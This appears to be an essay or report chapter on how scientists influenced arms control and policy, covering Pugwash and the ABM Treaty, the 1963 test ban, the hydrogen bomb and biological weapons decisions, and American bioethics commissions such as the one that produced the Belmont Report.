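Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack would destroy half of the victim's arsenal. The victim could still retaliate with 500 warheads, enough to ruin the attacker, so neither side has much reason to attack. Both sides then build defences that can stop 400 warheads. After a surprise attack, the number of warheads that the victim could land on the attacker would be

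1,000 × ½ − 400 = 100.

Neither government can now be sure of deterring the other. To land 500 warheads again, each would need 900 to survive an attack, and so 1,800 in total. Each defence would have led the other side to add 800 warheads, and both countries would have spent a great deal of money to end up as vulnerable as before.

Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. In the example, before anyone adds warheads, a government without defences would face 500 warheads if it struck first and up to 1,000 if the other side did. Either number would destroy the country, so it would gain little by striking first. With defences on both sides, the numbers would fall to 100 and up to 600, and that difference might persuade a leader who believed war was coming anyway to strike first.

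Even a poor defence can provoke a build-up, because the other side's military planners have to allow for the possibility that it will work. In 1962–63 the Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow, and it eventually built 64. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who has long worked on arms control, writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that the United States responded by developing missiles with multiple warheads, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

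This argument came from the American specialists whom Adler described in *The emergence of cooperation*, not from Pugwash. They had worked out the main ideas by about 1960. One of them was the engineer Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to two presidents. He wrote that his work as staff director of a secret government study in 1957 had convinced him that no defence could protect the American people in a nuclear war.

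The treaty the two governments signed in May 1972 fitted the argument closely. It barred each country from building a defence of its whole territory and allowed it to defend only two places, its capital and one field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty was part of the SALT I package, which also included a temporary agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

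### From American scientists to Soviet scientists

Supporters of Track II diplomacy make several claims for it, and the ABM case supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim about unofficial talks | Evidence from the ABM case |
|---|---|
| Participants develop new policy ideas together | None, since the Americans brought the idea with them |
| Participants change their minds | Strong |
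| They would not have changed their minds otherwise | Some, but weak |
| They persuade their governments | Some, but weak |
| The talks build trust and spread information | Strong for trust between scientists; none for governments sharing their plans |
| The resulting policy benefits both sides | Some, but weak |

At the end of January 1964, scientists at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, discussed a paper on missile defence and the arms race by two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical, but later that year he was more sympathetic. Two American scientists who had met him before and after the change attributed it to his informal meetings with Americans in between. At a 1967 Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them.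 By then at least part of the Soviet delegation was willing to support the American view in front of foreigners.

There is also testimony from the Soviet side. After President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of senior Soviet scientists wrote to their American colleagues. Von Hippel (2013) reports that they recalled how American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive, and asked whether American scientists had changed their minds. The Soviet scientists had a reason to bring this up, because they wanted Americans to oppose Reagan's programme. But people rarely volunteer that their rivals talked them out of a mistake, and the Soviet account matches what the Americans remembered.

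It is harder to show that Soviet scientists needed Pugwash to reach the same view. They could read American journals, and some Soviet critics of missile defence who never attended a conference came to their position by reading and thinking for themselves. But American authors usually wrote about American interests. In person, American scientists could explain why limits would also serve the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again at the next meeting. Soviet scientists also had more reason to believe a colleague they had known for years than an article in a foreign magazine. When the conferences began, the two groups had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear policy.

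Most of the persuasion probably happened outside the main conferences, in the bilateral group and in informal meetings. The political scientist Bernd Kubbig (1998), who used sources that nobody had systematically evaluated before, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers". He found that the conferences mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limitations. Without the conferences, though, the scientists would probably not have made the personal contacts they needed to form a smaller group.

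### From Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders

A handful of people decided the Soviet position, including the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that scientists influenced them. It shows that Soviet participants in Pugwash, or their superiors in the Academy, knew these leaders and had opportunities to speak to them at important moments. Government officials attended the Doty group's meeting in December 1967, and one Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent who could have reported to the leadership.

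This is good evidence of access, but there is very little direct evidence of advice. In one known case, the president of the Soviet Academy argued at an important meeting for concentrating on deterrence, but the subject was offensive weapons. Historians have found hardly any record of a scientist making the case against missile defence to a Soviet leader. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Russian Peace and Democracy's notes from a conversation during his research, mentions that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. The claim that such conversations were decisive therefore relies on inference.

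Some accounts are more confident than this evidence allows. Von Hippel's 1989 *Physics Today* article "Arms Control Physics" credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government. In 2025 von Hippel said simply that American scientists had convinced Soviet scientists, who had convinced their leaders.

The Soviet government eventually defended limits on missile defence in terms of strategic stability, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. Someone must have explained these ideas to Soviet leaders, plausibly their own scientists. However, the leaders could also have learned them from American officials, or used them because they knew the Americans would respond well.

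American officials had been trying to persuade the Soviet Union to limit ABM systems. Nazarkin (2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that an American official raised the idea of giving up major ABM systems on 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened. In June 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it, insisting that defensive weapons were not the problem.

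The ABM case is a better test of expert influence than most because Kosygin opposed the recommendation and was part of the government that adopted it five years later. His reaction suggests that hearing the argument from an American official was not enough, at least at first. Soviet leaders had good reason to suspect that McNamara wanted to protect an American advantage, and would have been less suspicious of the same argument from members of their own Academy.

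But much else changed between 1967 and 1972. Adler lists several other reasons why Soviet leaders wanted a strategic arms treaty. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology and knew that missiles with multiple warheads were coming. They also wanted to secure their new equality with the United States, improve relations with the West and save money. Brezhnev and Kosygin seem to have been eager for almost any arms control success. Evangelista's later lecture slides, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), also list equality, cost and a genuine fear of war among the conditions that helped cooperation. In his book, he argues that none of the other considerations was decisive for missile defence.

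A treaty also needed American consent, and there the scientists worked much more openly. Johnson approved a national missile defence in 1967, under pressure from Nixon, who had accused him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead. According to von Hippel, the Army then decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, where residents objected. Congress started listening to the system's scientific critics only after these protests. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed it. Nixon eventually had to trade the American system for limits on the Soviet one.

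Nixon's officials could favor the treaty without accepting the whole theory of strategic stability. The National Security Archive notes that they valued it because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat. Leaders on both sides could therefore adopt the scientists' policy for their own reasons.

### Whether the treaty depended on the scientists

Two accounts of the Soviet decision fit the surviving evidence about equally well. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers had all become pessimistic about missile defence by the time negotiations began in 1969. The leaders wanted an agreement, and they would give up almost nothing by limiting a technology that didn't work. They would have agreed whether or not any scientist had told them that defences were destabilising.

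In the second account, Evangelista's, Soviet leaders and some of their advisers still hoped to build a useful system. Giving up that hope would have been a real sacrifice, which a general wish for better relations probably would not have justified. The scientists' warnings would then have been crucial.

If each account has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that Soviet agreement depended on the scientists is at most 50%. The figure for Pugwash itself should be lower. Even if the second account is correct, American officials might have persuaded the Soviet leaders during the negotiations, and Soviet scientists might have reached the same conclusions without the conferences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the scientists' advice was indispensable in 80% of the cases covered by the second account, and that in 75% of those the scientists would not have given it without Pugwash. The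 chance that the agreement depended on Pugwash would be

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 30%.

If these numbers are right, the Soviet Union would probably have accepted the limits anyway. But a 30% chance that Pugwash was necessary for a major treaty would still be an extraordinary result for an organisation with so little money. People who call Pugwash a great success and people who say it probably wasn't decisive may therefore agree about the evidence.

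The treaty's value also depends on which account is right. If Soviet leaders had already lost faith in missile defence, the treaty prevented little that they would otherwise have built. If they still believed in it, the treaty restrained them more, and the scientists mattered. Either way, the direct effect on the arms race was probably small. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and the United States had no plans to defend against a full-scale Soviet attack. The political benefits were clearer. The agreement improved relations and made later negotiations easier.

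An ordinary unofficial dialogue is unlikely to produce similar results. In this case, the Soviet participants had unusually good access to their leaders, the two groups met often enough over several years to trust each other, and the governments were already interested in an agreement.

### The 1963 test ban

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists had developed the idea of placing sealed "black boxes" of instruments in each country to record earth tremors. British Pugwash (2025) says that this meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the treaty.

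This claim is doubtful because the seismic instruments, or black boxes, were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty allowed. Negotiators left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on how to verify it. The United States wanted at least eight inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The black boxes might have resolved this dispute, but the governments signed a treaty that did not need them. The proposal may have helped keep the talks going, but it cannot explain the terms of the agreement.

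Public alarm about radioactive fallout explains those terms much better. In March 1954 Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. By the end of 1962 the nuclear powers had set off explosions equivalent to more than 500 million tons of TNT. A survey of children's teeth in St. Louis made many Americans worry about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. The treaty banned the tests that spread most of the fallout but allowed other tests to continue, so von Hippel calls it an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty.

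Scientists contributed to this alarm, but often outside Pugwash. The American chemist Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov both estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually cause millions of cancers and genetic defects. Pauling campaigned publicly and protested outside the White House. Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, appealed privately to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

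The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to war less than a year before the treaty, which gave both another reason to want an agreement. They also had ways of communicating other than Pugwash. Official experts from East and West had met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to monitor a test ban, and formal negotiations had followed. Kraft and Sachse mention the historian Allen Pietrobon's research on Norman Cousins, an American who carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 to August 1963. Because so many other influences favored a treaty, Pugwash has a weaker claim to have made the difference in 1963 than in 1972. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* does argue that scientists and activists influenced Khrushchev, and a reviewer in Physics Today found the book's overall argument powerful.

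### How much credit Pugwash deserves

The most generous assessment is a memorandum on the first fifteen years of Pugwash, drafted in September 1972 for the governing body of the Soviet Academy. Evangelista, who found it in Millionshchikov's papers, treats it as Millionshchikov's view. The memorandum credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements: the test ban, the ABM Treaty, SALT I, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed.

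This document deserves some weight because it was internal and dates from the year of the ABM Treaty, whereas many other claims come from memoirs and anniversary publications. But Millionshchikov had helped lead the project he was describing, and he was reporting to the institution that sponsored it. He also had a low standard for influence. Scientists discussed all six subjects at Pugwash before governments reached agreements on them, but diplomats and officials were discussing them elsewhere too.

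In his literature review, Rubinson gives a narrower list, finding that historians associate Pugwash mainly with the treaties of 1963 and 1972. He cites people closely involved in the negotiations who gave it credit for both. He also suggests that its influence on Soviet policy may have been greatest in the 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev relied on advisers who had attended the conferences. In a book about Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) are more reserved, referring to its "modest impact on world politics".

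Kraft and Sachse doubt that anyone can measure influence in such a secretive field, and suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. But an organisation can survive because its participants value the meetings, so longevity is weak evidence that governments acted on its advice. Governments' interest in the conferences is stronger evidence. From about 1960, American and British officials who had been suspicious of Pugwash began to see it as a useful way to communicate with Moscow, and people close to both governments started to attend.

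At a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima in November 2025, von Hippel argued more generally that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. This fits American policy well in both cases. Fallout made parents worry about nuclear testing, and the plan to put interceptors in the suburbs raised similar worries about missile defence.

The explanation fits the Soviet Union less well, because its citizens had few ways to put pressure on the government. Evangelista's 2023 slides similarly list popular activism as a factor mainly in the United States and scientists' privileged access to leaders as a factor in the Soviet Union. But access did not guarantee influence. Sakharov had as strong a claim to be heard on nuclear weapons as any Soviet scientist, yet Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer large tests.

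## Confidential advice to presidents on the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons

Access to leaders did not guarantee influence in Washington either. In October 1949 a committee of eminent scientists advised the American government against building the hydrogen bomb, and three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, as his science advisers had recommended. The advice was confidential both times, and the physicist Lee DuBridge took part in each case. The government has since declassified much of what the scientists wrote, along with minutes of some of the meetings that followed.

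An earlier appeal had failed more completely. In June 1945 seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that a surprise attack would lead to a nuclear arms race. The same month, a panel of scientific advisers that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The officials in charge kept to their plan, and it is not clear that Truman ever saw the Franck Report.

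### The case against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. Some physicists and politicians wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

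The members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general. The General Advisory Committee (1949) urged the AEC to seek ways to produce more bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a working Super within five years, though nobody could be sure that a design would work without building and exploding it. Deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more, so the only limit on the bomb's power was the size that a plane or ship could carry.

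The majority of the committee put the Super's energy at 100 to 1,000 times that of existing atomic bombs, but the area it would damage at only 20 to 100 times. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area grows with the square of the radius. For a bomb 1,000 times as powerful, the damaged area would therefore increase by a factor of

1,000^(2/3) = 100.

A hundred ordinary atomic bombs could destroy the same area as one Super with a tenth of the energy, and the air force could aim them at separate targets. The Super's advantage was greatest against targets as large as a big city, so using it would mean killing huge numbers of civilians. The committee was also not sure that it would destroy more area per dollar.

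All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to humanity outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

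Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, used even stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect another power's test without inspections. Their proposal addressed the fear of a Soviet bomb more directly, because a refusal to sign or a detected test would have given the United States a reason to reconsider.

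### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners were also divided. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), records that the chairman, David Lilienthal, and two others recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing it would offer the Soviet Union a monopoly, and that Soviet leaders might hesitate to start a war if a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. Henry Smyth, who sided with Lilienthal, replied that a decision to hold off would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

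Both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States. Lilienthal replied that atomic bombs already provided enough deterrence. For anyone who doubted this, the estimate was a strong reason to start work immediately.

The committee's opponents were already campaigning for the bomb. The commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence were the best known. Members of Congress had visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and returned enthusiastic about an immediate programme. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950), planned to take up the matter within weeks and pressed Truman to approve the bomb. Another member, Senator Edwin Johnson, mentioned the secret weapon on television on 1 November,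 and newspapers soon reported it.

The General Advisory Committee wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. But its report stayed secret until 1974, so the public could not read the scientists' reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb when doing so might have affected the decision.

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defence Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, warned that giving up the weapon would be foolish. On 31 January Truman's three advisers recommended that the AEC find out whether the bomb would work, although Lilienthal had strong misgivings. Their meeting with Truman lasted a few minutes. By one official's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United States therefore had no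 choice. He announced his decision the same day.

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design in 1955. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically correct. In the committee's favour, the United States also tested an ordinary fission bomb in November 1952 that was more than 30 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so waiting would not have left the country defenceless. However, Soviet scientists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement, and one of them, Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would not have responded to American restraint. The committee may have been right that restraint was safe but too hopeful about its effect on Moscow.

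### How the 1969 review began

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, but the public controversy of the late 1960s was mostly about chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah where the military had been testing nerve gas, and in July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American base on Okinawa. In an April 1969 editorial quoted in a chronology by CBW Events, the *New York Times* complained that since 1964 nobody had been able to find out how much the government was spending on these weapons, and raised Representative Richard McCarthy's questions about when the United States would use them.

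On 30 April Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected more criticism. On 28 May Henry Kissinger, now the national security adviser, ordered several government departments to carry out a study. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) includes both men's memoranda, along with others from the White House files.

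The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was well placed to take advantage of the review. He had helped organise a petition against chemical and biological warfare that about 5,000 scientists signed, and he knew Kissinger from Harvard. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), an article for the Richard Nixon Foundation, describes a chance meeting between the two at an airport. Meselson gave Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use to the United States. In September 1969 he privately circulated a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons that the United States had not ratified. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the paper among the key documents.

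The President's Science Advisory Committee made a similar case in a study completed during the summer, which recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the existing stocks. DuBridge, now Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the findings and sent them to Kissinger on 22 October. He also advised publicizing the decision widely, since the government's earlier inconsistency had made people cynical.

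### The argument inside the government

On 30 October 1969, Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials to prepare options for Nixon. According to a staff summary for the National Security Council, the president's main forum on defence and foreign policy, lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Recognising a biological attack, retaliating in kind and infecting the enemy could take a long time, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs opposed keeping a full arsenal.

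The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show how isolated the military's representative was. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defended a full capability, including weapons that would make people ill but usually not kill them. He gave the example of an attack on an island, where an agent could give people a high fever for a week or more. When Kissinger asked whether it would kill people who were already weak, Vannoy conceded that some children, elderly people and invalids might die. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, said there was little evidence that such an attack would work.

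When the full National Security Council met on 18 November, even the Joint Chiefs did not press hard to keep biological weapons. General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, argued for keeping the stocks and the option of producing more, but later said that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. He was willing to accept a small defensive research programme. The minutes appear in Air University's document collection *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*.

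Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare, partly to protect the chemical arsenal. He said at the meeting that chemical weapons were a deterrent and biological weapons were not, and complained that people who opposed one kind also turned against the other. DuBridge agreed with him on both kinds of weapon and added that a biological attack might take two weeks to show its effects, and retaliation another two.

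Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and limit its research to defence. His written order allowed research on offensive methods if scientists needed it to design defences. He promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but kept chemical weapons for retaliation and continued to allow tear gas and herbicides in war. The military destroyed its biological stocks over the next few years, although the CIA secretly kept a small collection that included 100 grams of anthrax.

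The order closely matched the Science Advisory Committee's recommendations, but Nixon might have reached the same decision without the scientists. Laird had asked for the review before the committee finished its study, and by October almost every agency favoured renunciation. Nixon also expected political credit. According to a diary entry that Wampler cites, Nixon thought the decision would give the liberals on his staff "something to think about".

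Another explanation is that the weapons were too effective. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker notes that field trials had shown they could kill on a large scale, and that the government may have wanted to keep them from poorer hostile countries. The October minutes give this some support, since everyone present agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. But Meselson also worried that American research would help other countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so he could have had some influence even if this was the government's motive.

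Nixon would therefore probably have given up at least the lethal weapons without Meselson or the Science Advisory Committee. The scientists may have had more influence on how complete the renunciation was. Nixon had not said what he would do about toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists can sometimes make. DuBridge wanted to classify them as chemicals, and the Defence Department wanted to keep researching how to synthesise them. Meselson circulated a paper on toxins in January 1970, and in February Nixon renounced toxin weapons however they were made. The timing suggests that the paper may have influenced him, but leaving a loophole would also have embarrassed the White House after such a well-publicised announcement.

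### From the renunciation to the Biological Weapons Convention

The idea of a separate treaty on biological weapons came from the British government, which had presented a draft in the summer of 1969. American officials at first had doubts about it because they could not verify compliance. Vannoy told the October meeting that, without on-site inspections, the United States could not know whether a country was able to produce such weapons.

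Giving up the weapons unilaterally made this problem less serious. Two State Department officials explained at the same meeting that once the United States had limited itself to research, it would have less to lose from an unverifiable treaty and could judge the treaty by what other countries gave up. Nixon's order endorsed the principles of the British draft. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it agreed to deal with biological weapons first.

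The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate on 10 August. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons but has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. The scientists contributed to the treaty indirectly by helping to make the case for the American renunciation, which made it easier for the United States to support a treaty that British diplomats had already proposed.

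### Why the outcomes differed

| Condition | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | Biological weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived military value | High among the military chiefs, but scientists disputed it | Low in every agency except the Joint Chiefs |
| Rival's recent action | Soviet atomic test in August 1949 | No clear evidence of a Soviet build-up |
| Official review | Began with the need to respond to the Soviet test | Began with the need to respond to public criticism |
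| Allies in government | Three of the five AEC commissioners | The defence secretary and nearly every agency |
| Unity among scientists | Advisers nearly united, but prominent physicists lobbied for the bomb | Advisers united, with no comparable lobby on the other side |

All five conditions were more favourable in 1969, so comparing the outcomes cannot show which condition mattered most. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often confidential advice succeeds. They do show that fame and access are not enough, since Oppenheimer's committee failed to persuade the president even though few groups of scientists have been more distinguished.

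How useful a weapon seemed militarily also affected the arguments scientists could make against it. In 1949 DuBridge signed a largely moral case against the hydrogen bomb, which the same committee expected to work. In 1969 he could tell Nixon that biological weapons would be of little use, which gave officials who did not share his moral views a reason to agree with him.

Truman's question about the Russians suggests that Soviet actions weighed heavily with him. Nixon's advisers believed they had much less to fear. A CIA official told the October meeting that the agency had no information on Soviet plans for biological weapons and that the evidence was at best ambiguous. Clear proof of a large Soviet programme would have strengthened the Joint Chiefs' case considerably.

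Both presidents could draw on an official review, but the reviews were framed differently. The General Advisory Committee met to consider whether the AEC was doing enough for the country's defence, so a recommendation to hold back needed special justification. Kissinger's study set out several policies for biological weapons, including confining the programme to defensive research.

Allies in the bureaucracy mattered partly because of what they controlled. Lilienthal was about to leave office, and his agency built bombs for a military that wanted the hydrogen bomb. Laird ran the department that owned the biological weapons, so his willingness to give them up made it hard for anyone else to call them essential.

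The 1949 committee's unity was questioned at the 1954 hearing that ended with Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. He had testified that the members were surprisingly unanimous, but Glenn Seaborg, who missed the meeting, had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude the country should hold back. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed an exchange in which Oppenheimer admitted that the majority's statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Truman may have found the advice easier to reject because it went beyond the immediate question and because other leading physicists disagreed with it.

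Nixon's other choices in 1969 are a better test of the scientists' power, because the president, the review and most of the advisers were the same. Meselson's petition had also called for an end to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but Nixon kept both. Public anger over these chemicals was at least as strong as over germ weapons, so anger alone cannot explain why the scientists got their way only on germ weapons. The military hardly expected to use germ weapons, but it was using tear gas and herbicides every day and thought they were saving American lives.

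## National bioethics commissions and the laws they produced

National bioethics commissions mostly work in public and make recommendations to whole departments or legislatures, whereas the scientists who helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons advised him in confidence. In the 1970s and 1980s, a few commissions affected the law unusually directly. One American commission reshaped the federal rules for research on people, another helped give the states a common definition of death, and a British committee proposed the limit on embryo research that Parliament enacted in 1990. Later American commissions had equally distinguished members but led to far less legislation.

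### How an official commission works

A legislature, president or minister creates the commission and gives it a mandate that sets its topics and usually its deadline. The members, often about a dozen, keep their ordinary jobs and meet for a day or two each month. A paid staff gathers evidence, orders papers from outside experts and drafts the reports. The commission hears witnesses, argues over the drafts and publishes its recommendations, sometimes with dissents. Most commissions then dissolve.

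The effect of a commission's report depends partly on whether the mandate requires the government to respond. Usually it does not, so officials who dislike a report can wait for people to forget it. The first American bioethics commission had a stronger mandate.

### The National Commission's right to an answer

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. It kept effective treatment from them long after other patients could get it. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972. In July 1974 Nixon signed the *National Research Act*, in which Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, explains that Congress wanted a public examination of more than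 the Tuskegee study, and told the commission to report to Congress as well as to the executive branch.

The Act required eleven members from fields such as medicine, law, ethics and theology. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were a minority. The members elected their own chair and could demand information from any federal agency.

Under section 205 of the Act, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could reject the commission's advice but could not lawfully ignore it. He had 60 days to publish each recommendation and had to let interested people submit "written data, views, and arguments". He then had 180 days to decide whether to adopt it. If he agreed, he had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible", and if he refused, he had to publish "an adequate statement of the reasons for his determination". His department printed the commission's report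 on research in prisons unchanged, with a note that the department did not necessarily agree with it.

Another clause gave the commission even more leverage. The department could not fund research on living fetuses until the commission had recommended a policy on it. The only exception was research that aimed to save the fetus. According to Gray, this was a compromise between Senators Edward Kennedy and James Buckley. Scientists who wanted the work to resume needed the commission to finish its report, which the Act required within four months.

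The deadline forced members who disagreed deeply about abortion to start bargaining immediately, in front of reporters. They met every month on a Friday and Saturday, with a dinner or social event in between, and went through the staff's drafts line by line. They also asked their first executive director, an NIH official, to resign because the commission was supposed to judge research that NIH paid for. Gray thinks these early months gave the members firm control of the commission's work. Their report ended the ban on funding, although politicians intervened again later.

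### From the Belmont Report to federal rules

The commission's best-known work is the Belmont Report, a short statement of ethical principles that takes its name from the conference centre where the members met for four days in February 1976. The department, which became the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 1980, published it in April 1979. The full text, in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles and a practical requirement that follows from each:

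- Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot fully do so. It leads to the requirement of informed consent.
- Beneficence means avoiding harm, and making the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as one can. Researchers must therefore assess risks and benefits systematically.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. It requires a fair selection of subjects.

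The commission did not think the principles would settle every case. For example, respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for an experiment, but prison life may pressure them to volunteer, and then the same principle calls for protecting them.

The third requirement is the easiest to trace into law. Suppose a researcher wants to test a risky drug on patients at a public hospital because they are poor, close at hand and unlikely to complain. Under the Belmont Report, a reviewer should ask whether the disease gives a reason to choose these patients, and who is likely to use the drug if it works. It would be unfair for poor patients to take the risks if mainly richer ones would benefit. The Tuskegee study failed on the first question because syphilis was not confined to poor, rural Black men.

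The requirement entered the regulations through a companion report on institutional review boards, the committees at universities and hospitals that approve research on people. After surveying boards, researchers and subjects at 61 institutions and holding three public hearings, the commission recommended that a board approve a study only if the selection of subjects was equitable. The department published the report in November 1978 and proposed a rule to that effect in August 1979. Some people objected that "equitable" was unclear and that boards would end up judging the design of experiments.

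The Department of Health and Human Services kept the requirement anyway. Its *Final Regulations Amending Basic HHS Policy for the Protection of Human Research* (1981) cited the commission's recommendation in calling for researchers to justify using people in institutions, or disproportionate numbers of poor people or members of minorities. The hypothetical researcher at the public hospital would now need a better reason than convenience to receive department funding.

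The same document addresses each of the commission's other recommendations on review boards and shows what the department accepted.

| Recommendation (1978) | Decision (1981) |
|---|---|
| Boards should check that the selection of subjects is equitable | Accepted |
| Boards should weigh risks against benefits | Accepted, but without considering the research's long-range effects on public policy |
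| Boards should have diverse members, including non-scientists | Accepted; the department added that a non-scientist must attend when the board reviews research at a meeting |
| Boards should check that the research methods suit the aims | Proposed in 1979, then dropped as a job for scientific reviewers |
| Boards should review all research on people at an institution that receives federal money for health research, whoever pays for it | Proposed in 1979 for institutions with HHS research grants, then dropped |

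The refusal to cover research that HHS neither conducted nor funded mattered most. About 100 people and organisations commented on the proposal to cover it, and a majority were opposed, some on grounds of academic freedom. The department's lawyers also found no clear basis for the proposal in the Act, so HHS merely urged institutions to protect the subjects of such research. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA had the same gap for much the same reason, since both sets of rules relied on the government's power to attach conditions to its grants.

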